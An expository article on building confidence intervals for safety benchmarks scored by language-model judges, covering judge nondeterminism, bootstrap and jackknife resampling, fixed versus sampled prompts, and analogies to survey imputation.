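# Confidence intervals for safety benchmarks graded by language models: must each bootstrap or jackknife replicate redraw the grades?

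## How a judged safety score is made, and what resampling does

A safety benchmark for language models is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the replies, used to estimate how often a model produces harmful output. Replies can run to several paragraphs and human graders are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a second language model to score them. The result is usually a percentage, to which careful publishers add a confidence interval. This is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated studies, would capture the true value in a stated share of them, most often 95%. Two standard methods for computing the range, the bootstrap and the jackknife, recompute the score on many altered copies of the data. Using a language model as the grader complicates this because it may give the same reply two different grades if it grades it twice.

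### From prompt to score

Suppose a prompt asks for help tracking a former partner's phone, and the model under test writes a response. A judge, meaning a language model with a particular grading prompt and settings, grades the exchange. In this example, the grade is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The prompt and its response together are one item. The score is the average grade over all items, which with grades of 0 and 1 is the share that the judge marks harmful.

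Counting the response as part of the item separates variation in the tested model's responses from variation in the judge's grades. The tested model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. On 32% of the prompts, the model switched at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. A language model also classified those responses, so some of the 32% may come from the judge. Judge variation is the difference in grades when the same saved response is graded again. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the page for its AILuminate safety benchmark, likewise lists evaluator errors separately from prompt sampling and variance in the responses.

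### Why a second grading can differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to the temperature setting. At temperature 1, the software picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a judge that gives "harmful" a probability of 0.6 will mark the item harmful in about six gradings out of ten. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle every grading should agree.

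Lowering the temperature removes much of the variation, but not all of it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers on 29 general tasks, 50 times each at temperature 1 and 10 times each at temperature 0. The share of verdicts that went against the judge's own majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These were not safety judgements, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which makes inconsistent verdicts more likely.

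Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the best account of the remainder. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor splits up and orders its sums. The probabilities for one user's request therefore shift slightly with how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the texts differ from that point on.

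Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large open model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a grade, there are many points where its text can diverge in this way.

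A fixed random seed does not prevent this, because it controls the random choice of tokens but not the underlying arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a GPT-4o Mini judge ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and its scores still varied. Outputs can also vary without batching. In the experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), requests were sent strictly one at a time, so none could share a batch, but outputs could still diverge when the server reused stored computations from an earlier request.

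Engineers can remove the batch effect by rewriting the routines so that the order of the sums no longer depends on batch size. With such routines, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. The routines are slower, however. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode. People who run their own judge can use this fix, but those who rent one through a commercial interface mostly cannot.

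Some safety benchmarks no longer use judges whose grades vary. Messing (2026) reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that AILuminate used an ensemble of judges in version 1.0 and has used a deterministic evaluator, trained by MLCommons itself, since version 1.2. A deterministic evaluator gives a response the same grade every time, though that grade may be wrong. Messing also points out that always taking the most probable token can hide a judge's uncertainty, because the output is equally stable whether the judge is confident or almost evenly split.

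### How often safety judges disagree with themselves

The most useful measurements for safety come from Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They tested whether rewording a safety policy, without changing its meaning, flips a judge's verdicts. As a baseline, they measured how often verdicts flip with no rewording. They sent each judge the identical prompt three times at temperature 0 and compared the three pairs of verdicts on each item. The baseline rate is the share of pairs that disagree.

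The items were records of AI agents at work. GPT-5.4-mini had 500, and each of the other judges had between 200 and 245 usable ones. Weng and colleagues later collected new grades with six reruns per item, and repeated the exercise on another benchmark, ATBench, and with a second safety policy.

| Judge | Main study | Later collection, six reruns | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
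| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 7.6% |

The bottom two rows suggest that a judge has no fixed rate. Claude-Haiku-4.5 was the steadiest judge in the main study but nearly the least steady under the second policy. Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose from 1.1% to 4.6% with the policy unchanged. The extra reruns do not explain the rise, because a three-rerun control from the same later collection gave 4.8%. Weng and colleagues note that the providers may have updated their models in between. Anyone who needs the rate for a benchmark should probably measure it on that benchmark, with the grading prompt in use. The main study's rates may also be inflated, because Weng and colleagues deliberately filled half of their sample from ASSEBench, one of their two sources, with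 ambiguous cases, which make up only about 10% of that benchmark.

Comparative safety judgements show a similar range. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer, for 2,303 pairs of responses, and asked again at temperature 0. Between 0.0% and 5.7% of the votes changed, depending on the judge. Win rates moved by at most 0.6 percentage points because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. They attribute the changes to small numerical noise from batching, which they say can change a vote only when the judge is close to indifferent.

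If they are right, the noise should be concentrated in a minority of items, and work on general-purpose judges suggests that it is. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. On one benchmark, the main judge's flip rate was 4.9% over all items, but about 40% among items whose grade from that judge ever changed. A judged benchmark therefore probably has a large group of items with stable grades and a smaller group whose grades are close to a coin toss.

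### The bootstrap and the jackknife on five items

Suppose five items are graded once each, and the grades are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The score is their average, 0.4. The textbook formula for the variance of a plain average is s²/n, where n is the number of items and s² is the sum of squared deviations from the average divided by n − 1. Here s² = 1.2/4 = 0.3, so the variance is 0.06 and the standard error, its square root, is 0.245. Resampling methods give much the same answer without a formula specific to the average, which is why people use them for more complicated scores.

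The bootstrap draws five items at random from the five, with replacement, so that some items turn up more than once and others not at all. One draw might consist of items 2, 4, 4, 5 and 1, with grades 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and a score of 0.6. Each such altered data set is a replicate. After B replicates with scores S₁, …, S_B and average S̄, the bootstrap variance is

v_boot = Σ (S_b − S̄)² / (B − 1).

For the five items, this approaches 0.048 as B grows. That limit is 0.06 multiplied by (n − 1)/n, which is 4/5 here. At 400 items the factor is 0.9975, so the difference is negligible. A 95% interval can extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, or, in the percentile version, run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the replicate scores.

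The delete-one jackknife involves no random draws. It leaves out each item in turn and recomputes the score on the rest. Leaving out an item with grade 1 gives 1/4 = 0.25, and leaving out an item with grade 0 gives 2/4 = 0.5, so the five replicate scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Any two replicates share most of their items, so their scores lie close together, and the formula has to scale the spread up:

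v_jack = [(n − 1)/n] Σ (S₍ᵢ₎ − S̄)²,

where S₍ᵢ₎ is the score without item i and S̄ is now the average of the n replicate scores. This gives 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06, exactly the textbook value.

With thousands of items, or a score that is slow to compute, leaving out one item at a time means too many replicates. The delete-a-group jackknife divides the items at random into G groups of roughly equal size and leaves out one whole group at a time:

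v_group = [(G − 1)/G] Σ (S₍g₎ − S̄)²,

where S₍g₎ is the score without group g. Five items do not split evenly, but the groups {1, 5}, {2, 3} and {4} show the mechanics. The replicate scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/4, and the variance comes out at 0.065. The groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} would have given 0.012. Three groups are far too few for a stable answer, and a real application would use several dozen if it could afford them.

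### A benchmark of 400 items

Now consider a benchmark large enough to be realistic. Write pᵢ for the probability that the judge marks item i harmful on a single draw. At temperature 1 this probability comes mostly from the random choice of tokens, and at temperature 0 from the state of the server. The benchmark has 400 items:

| Share of items | Number | pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 280 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 0.5 |
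| 10% | 40 | 1 |

The average of pᵢ is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.20, a harm rate of 20%.

The between-item variance, τ², is the variance of pᵢ across items. The average of pᵢ² is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.20² = 0.04, gives τ² = 0.11. The judge noise, ω², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of one grade around its item's pᵢ. Only the coin-toss items contribute, so ω² = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

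Suppose the judge grades every item m times, and the score averages all the grades. Item i then contributes the mean of its m grades. That mean varies for two reasons: another item in its place would have had a different pᵢ, which contributes τ², and the m grades scatter around pᵢ, which contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m, or ω²/m on average. Adding the two, and dividing by n because the score averages n independent items, gives

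variance of the score = (τ² + ω²/m) / n.

The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from a large population with this 70/20/10 make-up, that an item's grades are independent given pᵢ, and that a single judge with unchanging settings does all the grading.

With one grade per item, the variance is (0.11 + 0.05)/400 = 0.0004, and the standard error is 0.0200. With five, the variance is (0.11 + 0.01)/400 = 0.0003, and the standard error is 0.0173. In percentage points, the 95% interval narrows from 20 ± 3.9 to 20 ± 3.4. Even an unlimited number of grades would only reduce the standard error to 0.0166, because m does not affect τ². *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends drawing repeated answers from the tested model for a similar reason, since averaging reduces the part of the variance that comes from differences between repeated answers.

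Two independent grades of item i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the expected share of disagreeing pairs for this imaginary judge is 2ω², or 10%. That is somewhat above every rate in the table from Weng and colleagues, where GPT-5.4-mini's 6.8% corresponds to an ω² of 0.034 and Claude-Haiku-4.5's 0.7% to 0.0035. Messing's estimates for repeated calls on AILuminate items are also below the example's ω² of 0.05, ranging from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. The example therefore exaggerates the noise a little, which makes its effects easier to see.

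Messing also found that this noise made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score on 141 safety items, but that analysis averaged the noise over several judges, prompt wordings and repetitions as well as over items. With a single grade per item, only averaging over items reduces the noise, and in the 400-item example it accounts for 0.05 out of 0.16, or 31% of the variance.

### Stored grades or new ones

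Item 4 appeared twice in the bootstrap replicate above, with a grade of 1 both times, because the calculation used stored grades. The judge had graded each item once, and every replicate copied the result. One could instead send item 4 back to the judge for each appearance. If p₄ is 0.5, the two redrawn grades might well be 1 and 0, which would change the replicate's score. For a thousand bootstrap replicates of the 400-item benchmark, redrawing the grades takes 400,000 new judge calls, while using stored grades takes none.

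Survey statisticians often impute missing answers, which means they fill them in with values predicted from the answers that people did give. The prediction often includes a random element, such as copying the answer of a randomly chosen respondent of similar age and income, so filling the same gap twice can produce two different values. The statisticians' rule is to redraw these random imputations in every replicate. A judge's grade is also a random value that enters the data set as if it had been observed, which raises the question of whether each bootstrap or jackknife replicate of a judged benchmark must redraw the grades or can reuse the stored ones.

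## Choosing what the interval should cover

Whether stored grades are enough depends first on the claim the interval supports. Suppose the 400-item benchmark gives a harm rate of 20%. The developer could claim that the model responds harmfully to about 20% of prompts of this kind, or only that it responds harmfully to about 20% of these 400 prompts. The score is the same for both claims, but the intervals differ because an interval describes how much the score would vary if someone repeated the study, and repeating the study means something different for each claim.

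If the interval should cover prompts of this kind, a repeat of the evaluation would draw 400 new prompts from the same source and collect new responses and grades. Resampling items imitates that. If the interval should cover only these 400 prompts, the repeat would keep them and collect only new responses and grades. Resampling items would then make the interval too wide, because it would add variation from the choice of prompts, which is fixed in the repeat.

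### When the items stay fixed

The arithmetic is simplest when the responses stay fixed too, so that the claim covers 400 saved responses and only the grades can change. The 320 items with a pᵢ of 0 or 1 get the same grade every time. Each of the 80 coin-toss items has a grade variance of 0.25, and together these come to 20. The score divides the sum of the grades by 400, which divides the variance by 400², giving 20/160,000 = 0.000125. In general,

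variance of the score with fixed items = ω²/(nm).

If the items are fixed, the standard error is 0.0112 with one grade per item and 0.0050 with five. In percentage points, the 95% intervals are 20 ± 2.2 and 20 ± 1.0, compared with 20 ± 3.9 and 20 ± 3.4 when the items are a sample. The fixed-item intervals exclude the between-item variance τ², because no other items could have been chosen. With enough grades, their width would shrink almost to zero, whereas the standard error for sampled items cannot fall below 0.0166.

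However, one grade per item gives no estimate of this variance. Suppose the grades are 80 ones and 320 zeros. A consistent judge would produce them if pᵢ were 1 for 80 items and 0 for the rest, and the standard error would then be zero. A judge that marked every item harmful with probability 0.2 could produce the same grades, but ω² would then be 0.16 and the standard error 0.0200. The grades can't be used to tell which judge produced them. Bootstrapping within items doesn't help, because resampling a single grade always returns that grade.

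For fixed items, then, the whole interval has to come from new draws. Two grades per item are enough to start with. If p̂ᵢ is the share of item i's m grades that are 1, the estimate is

ω̂² = (1/n) Σ [m/(m − 1)] p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ).

With two grades per item, this is half the share of items whose grades disagree. If 40 of the 400 items disagree, the estimate is 0.05. The developer needs to collect the extra grades only once and can then use the estimate in the formula without calling the judge again for each replicate.

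### Regrading saved responses

Most claims about a fixed set of prompts are about how the model tends to respond to them, not just the responses it wrote in one run. Regrading saved responses measures only the variation in the judge's grades, so it understates the error in such claims by leaving out the variation in the tested model's responses.

Suppose the model complies with each of 80 prompts half the time and refuses otherwise, and the judge always grades compliance 1 and refusal 0. In the saved run, the model complied with 40 of these prompts and refused the other 40. The compliances are the 40 items in the example with a pᵢ of 1, and the refusals are 40 of the 280 with a pᵢ of 0. Regrading never changes any of these 80 grades, but a new run of the model would change about half of them.

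Each of the 80 prompts therefore adds a variance of 0.25 that regrading cannot detect or reduce. With five grades per saved response, the formula for fixed items gives a standard error of 0.0050. Across new runs of the same design, the variance would be 0.000125 + 0.000025 = 0.00015, and the standard error would be 0.0122. The reported interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

| What the claim covers | What changes in a repeat | Standard error, one grade | Standard error, five grades |
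|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts of this kind | Prompts, responses, grades | 0.0200 | 0.0173 |
| These 400 prompts | Responses, grades | 0.0158 | 0.0122 |
| These 400 saved responses | Grades | 0.0112 | 0.0050 |

Five judge calls per prompt are better used to grade five different responses once each. The standard error for these 400 prompts falls to 0.0071, and the spread among a prompt's five grades reflects variation in both the model's responses and the judge's grading. This requires 1,600 more responses from the tested model.

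How much this matters depends on the model. In *The Instability of Safety*, the Llama model changed its behaviour on 32% of prompts, but that figure covers 20 settings, so a single rerun would probably show fewer changes. Resampling whole items avoids the problem because each prompt comes with its own response and τ² already includes the variation from the model's randomness.

### How evaluators have chosen

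In 2024, scores on question-and-answer benchmarks rarely came with an interval. Evan Miller of Anthropic argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluators should treat the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, because a test is supposed to measure an underlying skill. Anthropic's companion post, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), added the practical reason that the original conclusions should generally hold on a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

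Later writers have mostly agreed that the interval should cover the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, would ignore that choice only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with a published question list or an attempt on an important open problem. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If both always give the same answers, rerunning them will always reproduce the two-point gap, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points. Messing also treats items as random draws but holds the judge fixed, which raises separate problems.

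In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two targets in NIST AI 800-3. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. In results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, the textbook standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose the target but asks them to state it.

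Two question sets with the same average score can differ in how much of the variance comes from repeated answers to the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. In one of NIST's examples, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent when they answered the same table question again, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. With equal numbers of questions, the table set would have the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy, while the single-run intervals for generalized accuracy would be about the same.

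Some developers have computed the fixed-set interval instead. OpenAI did so in its system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests, for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and for GPT-5 in August 2025. The score in the tests of dangerous capabilities was often pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. The bootstrap resampled the attempts within each problem and kept the same problems. Most of these tests did not need a judge, but an earlier OpenAI model graded the answers to the long-form biology questions.

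In both cards, OpenAI warns that the method can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets, because it leaves out differences between problems, and that its intervals can come out "overly tight". The risk is greatest for problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, if it makes only a few attempts at each. For example, a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail four attempts in a row with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Every bootstrap replicate of those four failures is again four failures, so the task adds nothing to the width of the interval.

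OpenAI's mention of very small datasets is too reassuring, though. Both standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio between them is the same at any size. In the 400-item example with five grades, the standard error for sampled items is about 3.5 times the one for fixed items, as it would be with 40,000 items. With a large benchmark, both intervals are narrower, so the difference may not matter.

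### Pooling every run

Treating every run of every item as a separate observation is wrong for both targets. With five grades for each of 400 items, this method counts 2,000 independent results, so the variance is 0.16/2,000 = 0.00008 and the standard error is 0.0089. That standard error is 1.9 times too small for prompts of this kind and 1.8 times too large for the saved responses.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on real data. They ran 16 models five times under each of two prompts on the 100 most recent public problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They dropped one problem because some responses were missing, which left 15,840 results. LeetCode's tests marked the programs, so nearly all of the variation between runs came from the models rather than from a judge. The arithmetic is the same for judged items,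 provided repeated results on an item are independent given its pᵢ.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues compared the pooled interval with one from a bootstrap that resampled problems and then runs within them, and with one from the formula for fixed items. The pooled interval was a median of 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems themselves. For GPT-4.1, under the more detailed prompt, the pooled interval was 8.6 percentage points wide, the bootstrap interval 18.2 and the fixed-item interval 4.1.

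Pooling understates the standard error because repeated runs of a problem usually give the same result. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems. Four more runs of such a problem add almost no information about how the model would do on other problems, but pooling counts them as four new observations. The size of the error depends on ρ = τ²/(τ² + ω²), the share of a single result's variance that comes from differences between items. For sampled items with m runs each, the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The median ρ was 0.744, which gives a factor of 1.99 for five runs, close to the measured 2.05.

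Zhou and colleagues also checked how often each interval contains its target, using 1,000 simulated data sets for each of three models. These are the results for data modelled on Qwen-Plus:

| Method for a 95% interval | Width (points) | Contains the rate for such problems | Contains the rate for these 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all runs | 8.4 | 66.6% | 100.0% |
| Resample problems, then runs | 17.3 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
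| Fixed-item formula | 4.1 | 34.7% | 93.6% |
| Resample runs within problems | 3.6 | 31.8% | 89.7% |

The bottom row is the method from OpenAI's 2025 cards. Its intervals are too narrow even for the fixed problems, because resampling m runs understates their variance by a factor of (m − 1)/m, which is 4/5 here. The formula with m/(m − 1) corrects this. For a claim about problems in general, the method's 95% interval contains the true value only about a third of the time.

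The choice also affects which models in a ranking can be told apart. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and, when they resampled problems, could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs at the 95% level.

### Which target to choose

For a published harm rate, the better target is usually all prompts of this kind, because most readers want to know how the model will behave on prompts nobody has tried yet, rather than on 400 particular ones. An interval that ignores the uncertainty from the choice of prompts will be too narrow for that purpose.

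The main objection is that hardly anyone draws benchmark prompts at random. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used the newest problems rather than a random sample, and they call the larger population an idealisation. The objection is stronger when developers choose prompts because they are hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Resampling those conversations would give an interval for other conversations that OpenAI might have chosen in the same way. The score would still not be an estimate for ordinary use, however wide the interval.

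Sometimes the test conversations are sampled from a real population. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI sampled uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations, excluding those with images or other media and those of users who had not agreed to such use. It had the new model rewrite the last response in each conversation, labelled the results automatically, and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would violate its harassment policy. An interval for the sampled conversations alone would be of little use here, since their only purpose is to represent the rest.

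Resampling must also match how the prompts were created. The maths benchmark MGSM consists of 250 questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports a standard error of 0.86 points if all 2,500 count as separate draws and 1.62 if each question and its translations count as one. A safety benchmark that puts each harmful request into several jailbreak templates has the same structure, so each replicate should keep or drop all versions of a request together.

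The fixed target is right when the list itself matters. For example, a developer who has patched 50 known jailbreaks wants to know whether those 50 still work. The fixed target may also be the only realistic one when there are very few items. The GPT-5 card includes a test with five simulated computer networks and 30 attempts at each. We can use those 150 attempts to estimate how reliably the model breaks into these five networks, but five is too few to learn much about networks in general, and resampling them would not change that.

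The choice matters less when the claim compares two models on the same prompts, because much of the difference between easy and hard prompts cancels out. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. Wang found that in such comparisons, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the sampling of questions. On the maths benchmark MATH500, the standard error from sampling questions was typically less than half the standard error from variation between answers. If it were exactly half, an interval covering new questions would be only 12% wider than one covering the fixed set, provided each model answers each question once.

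A developer who has repeated grades can report both intervals at no extra cost, as long as each is labelled with its target.

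## Why imputed survey answers must be redrawn in every replicate

Survey statisticians redraw random imputations because an interval that treats filled-in answers as real ones is too narrow. Suppose a survey asks 300 people how many hours they worked last week, and 200 of them answer. For each of the other 100, the survey team copies the answer of a randomly chosen respondent, a method called hot-deck imputation. The team then averages all 300 values. Assume that the people who did not answer differ from those who did only by chance, so the average has no systematic error.

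Write S² for the variance of hours worked in the population. The textbook formula, applied to the completed file, gives a variance of S²/300, or about 0.0033S². The true variance has two parts. The average rests on only 200 real answers, whose mean has a variance of S²/200. Copying then adds noise, because the 100 copies scatter around the respondents' mean and each counts for 1/300 of the average. Kim (2001), in *Variance Estimation After Imputation*, gives a general formula, which becomes the following when nothing else about people helps to predict their answers:

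variance of the average = S²/200 + 100·S²/300² = 0.0050S² + 0.0011S² = 0.0061S².

The true standard error is 1.35 times the reported one, and a nominal 95% interval contains the population average only about 85% of the time. Bootstrapping or jackknifing the completed file doesn't help, because with 300 stored values both methods give the same standard error as the textbook formula. Better predictions help only partly. If the imputations used other facts, such as occupation, and these explained half the variance in hours, Kim's formula implies coverage of about 90%.

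### Where the missing variance comes from

A copied answer has the same variance as a real one, S², because it comes from a random member of a random sample. But the copies are correlated with the real answers and with each other. A copy has a 1 in 200 chance of duplicating any particular respondent's answer, so the covariance between the two (a measure of how far they vary together) is S²/200. Any two copies have the same chance of coming from the same donor, so their covariance is also S²/200.

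The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. For these 300 values:

- the separate variances add up to 300S²;
- the 100 × 200 pairs of a copy and a real answer add 200S²;
- the 4,950 pairs of copies add 49.5S².

The total is 549.5S², and dividing by 300² gives the 0.0061S² from before. The textbook formula includes only the first 300S², so the whole shortfall comes from covariance, which arises because each filled-in value depends on who else answered and what they said.

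The textbook formula also understates the variance when the imputation is not random. Suppose the team fills every gap with the respondents' average. The true variance falls to S²/200, but the 100 identical values make the data look less spread out than they are, so the formula gives only 0.0022S². Coverage drops to about 81%, which is worse than with random copies. *Standard and reference‐based conditional mean imputation*, a paper on clinical trials, uses predicted averages of this kind and still repeats every step of the imputation in each bootstrap or jackknife replicate. Repeating the steps adds no noise because the predictions involve no random draw.

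By contrast, a judge that grades each response separately gives random grades, but one item's grade does not depend on the other items.

### Shifting the stored values

When a jackknife replicate leaves out a respondent, that person's answer stays in the file wherever the team copied it to fill in a missing answer. J.N.K. Rao and Jun Shao published a remedy in 1992 that keeps the copies but shifts them. As Rao explains in *Variance Estimation in the Presence of Imputation for Missing Data*, the statistician moves each imputed value in the replicate by the amount its expected value would have changed without the omitted respondent.

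For hot-deck imputation, that amount is the change in the respondents' mean. Suppose the 200 answers average 40 hours and the replicate leaves out someone who worked 59.9. The mean of the remaining 199 is 39.9, so the statistician lowers all 100 copies by 0.1. Leaving out someone who never answered changes no other values, because none were copied from that person.

In the example, this adjusted jackknife recovers both parts of the variance without new draws. Leaving out each of the 200 respondents in turn contributes about S²/200, and leaving out each of the 100 nonrespondents contributes about 100·S²/300². The second part is the noise from random copying, which the jackknife estimates from the scatter among the stored copies. Redrawing is therefore one way to meet a broader requirement, that each replicate reflect how the imputations depend on the respondents in it.

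The adjustment works only if leaving out one respondent changes the imputations gradually. Nearest-neighbour imputation copies the answer of the most similar respondent, so removing that respondent can abruptly replace one donor with another. Chen and Shao (2001), in *Jackknife variance estimation for nearest-neighbor imputation*, show that the unadjusted jackknife seriously underestimates the variance for this method too. According to Rao, the 1992 adjustment does not apply here, and Chen and Shao developed a version that adjusts the values only partially.

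### Imputing each bootstrap sample again

Jun Shao and Randy Sitter proposed a more general method in 1996. Their rule, in the words of Chauvet (2025), in *A review of bootstrap methods for survey sampling*, is to impute the bootstrap data sets "in exactly the same way as the original data". Lahiri (2003), in *On the Impact of Bootstrap in Survey Sampling and Small-Area Estimation*, gives the steps for hot-deck imputation. With 300 people, they are:

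1. Draw 299 people at random with replacement, and leave the nonrespondents' answers blank. (Drawing one fewer than the sample size corrects the bootstrap's slight underestimate of the variance.)
2. Fill each blank by copying a random respondent from this bootstrap sample.
3. Compute the average, repeat the first two steps many times, and take the variance of the averages.

A respondent who is not in the bootstrap sample cannot be a donor, and one who appears three times is three times as likely to be chosen as one who appears once. The copied answers therefore vary with the respondents, as they would in a new survey, and the variance is again about 0.0061S².

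The bootstrap needs no special formula for each kind of imputation, but it takes more computing and storage. According to *Accounting for Imputation Error Variance for Establishment Data*, by Krenzke, Montaquila and Mohadjer, an agency must give outside analysts a separate set of imputed values for every bootstrap replicate. For the adjusted jackknife, it only has to provide one imputed value per missing answer and a label for the group of possible donors.

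The correction can be large in real surveys. Lahiri describes a study that applied a variant of Shao and Sitter's method to data on 47,105 teachers from the 1993–94 US Schools and Staffing Survey. One question asked which other job the teacher did at the school, and 24% of the answers were imputed. With this method, the standard error for one answer category was 2.1 times the traditional one, so the traditional variance was less than a quarter of what it should have been.

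The results can also be erratic. Krenzke and colleagues compared several methods on the revenues and costs of about 2,400 treatment facilities. Across facility types, the adjusted jackknife gave standard errors between 1.02 and 1.25 times the naive ones, whereas the bootstrap with 200 samples gave ratios from 0.69 to 1.33. Krenzke and colleagues explain that the naive standard errors came from a jackknife, so the bootstrap ratios also reflect differences between the two resampling methods. Ratios below 1 therefore do not mean that missing answers made the estimates more precise. The comparison cannot show which method was more accurate because the true values were unknown.

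Another difficulty arises when a survey divides the population into many strata and samples only two units from each. A bootstrap that draws one fewer unit than the stratum's sample size then draws one unit per stratum, so each replicate is half as large as the survey. It averages over half as many imputed values, which doubles the imputation noise. Saigo, Shao and Sitter (2001), in *A repeated half-sample bootstrap and balanced repeated replications for randomly imputed data*, solve this by choosing half the units in each stratum and entering each of them twice, which gives the replicate its full size and the right amount of imputation noise.

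Saigo and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap variance must be computed more carefully when each replicate has new imputations. One mistake is to measure the replicates' deviations from the original estimate instead of from their own average. The original estimate contains its own imputation noise, so in the 300-person example this would raise the bootstrap variance from 0.0061S² to 0.0072S² on average.

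### Proper and improper imputation

Donald Rubin's method, multiple imputation, needs no replicates. The statistician fills the gaps M times, which produces M completed files, and reports the average of the M estimates. The variance formula is

total variance = W + (1 + 1/M)B,

where W is the average of the textbook variances from the M files and B is the variance of the M estimates.

With hot-deck imputation, this formula underestimates the variance. For the 300 people, W is 0.0033S² and B is 0.0011S², so with a very large M the total is 0.0044S². The reported average then contains almost no copying noise, but its true variance is still S²/200, or 0.0050S². The estimate is too small because all the files copy from the same 200 respondents, so B includes the variation from choosing donors but not the variation from which 200 people responded.

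Rubin calls an imputation method "proper" if it meets the conditions under which his formula works. Roughly, the imputations must also reflect uncertainty about the model or pool of donors behind them. Hot-deck imputation is improper, but the approximate Bayesian bootstrap can fix it. Before filling each file, the statistician draws 200 donors with replacement from the 200 respondents and copies answers only from them. This raises B to 0.0017S² and the total variance to the correct 0.0050S².

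*Maximum likelihood multiple imputation* (von Hippel, 2012) shows that improper imputation, which skips the extra random step, gives slightly more precise estimates despite its name and takes less computing. Skipping the step invalidates only Rubin's variance formula. Proper imputation can also be hard to achieve, since a method may be proper for one analysis of a file and improper for another.

Even proper imputations can give the wrong interval if the imputer and the analyst make different assumptions, a problem called uncongeniality. The review *Multiple Imputation* (2018) says that Rubin's formula is generally safe when the imputer's model is the more flexible of the two. Bartlett and Hughes (2019) tested other cases in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*. In one simulation, the imputation model used data on both men and women but ignored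 sex, while the analysis covered only men. In another, both models wrongly assumed that the errors had the same spread for men and women.

| Method for a 95% interval | Imputed files | Coverage, men only | Coverage, unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's formula, 10 imputations | 10 | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| 200 bootstrap samples, 10 imputations each | 2,000 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 200 bootstrap samples, 2 imputations each, noise removed | 400 | 95.0% | 94.1% |

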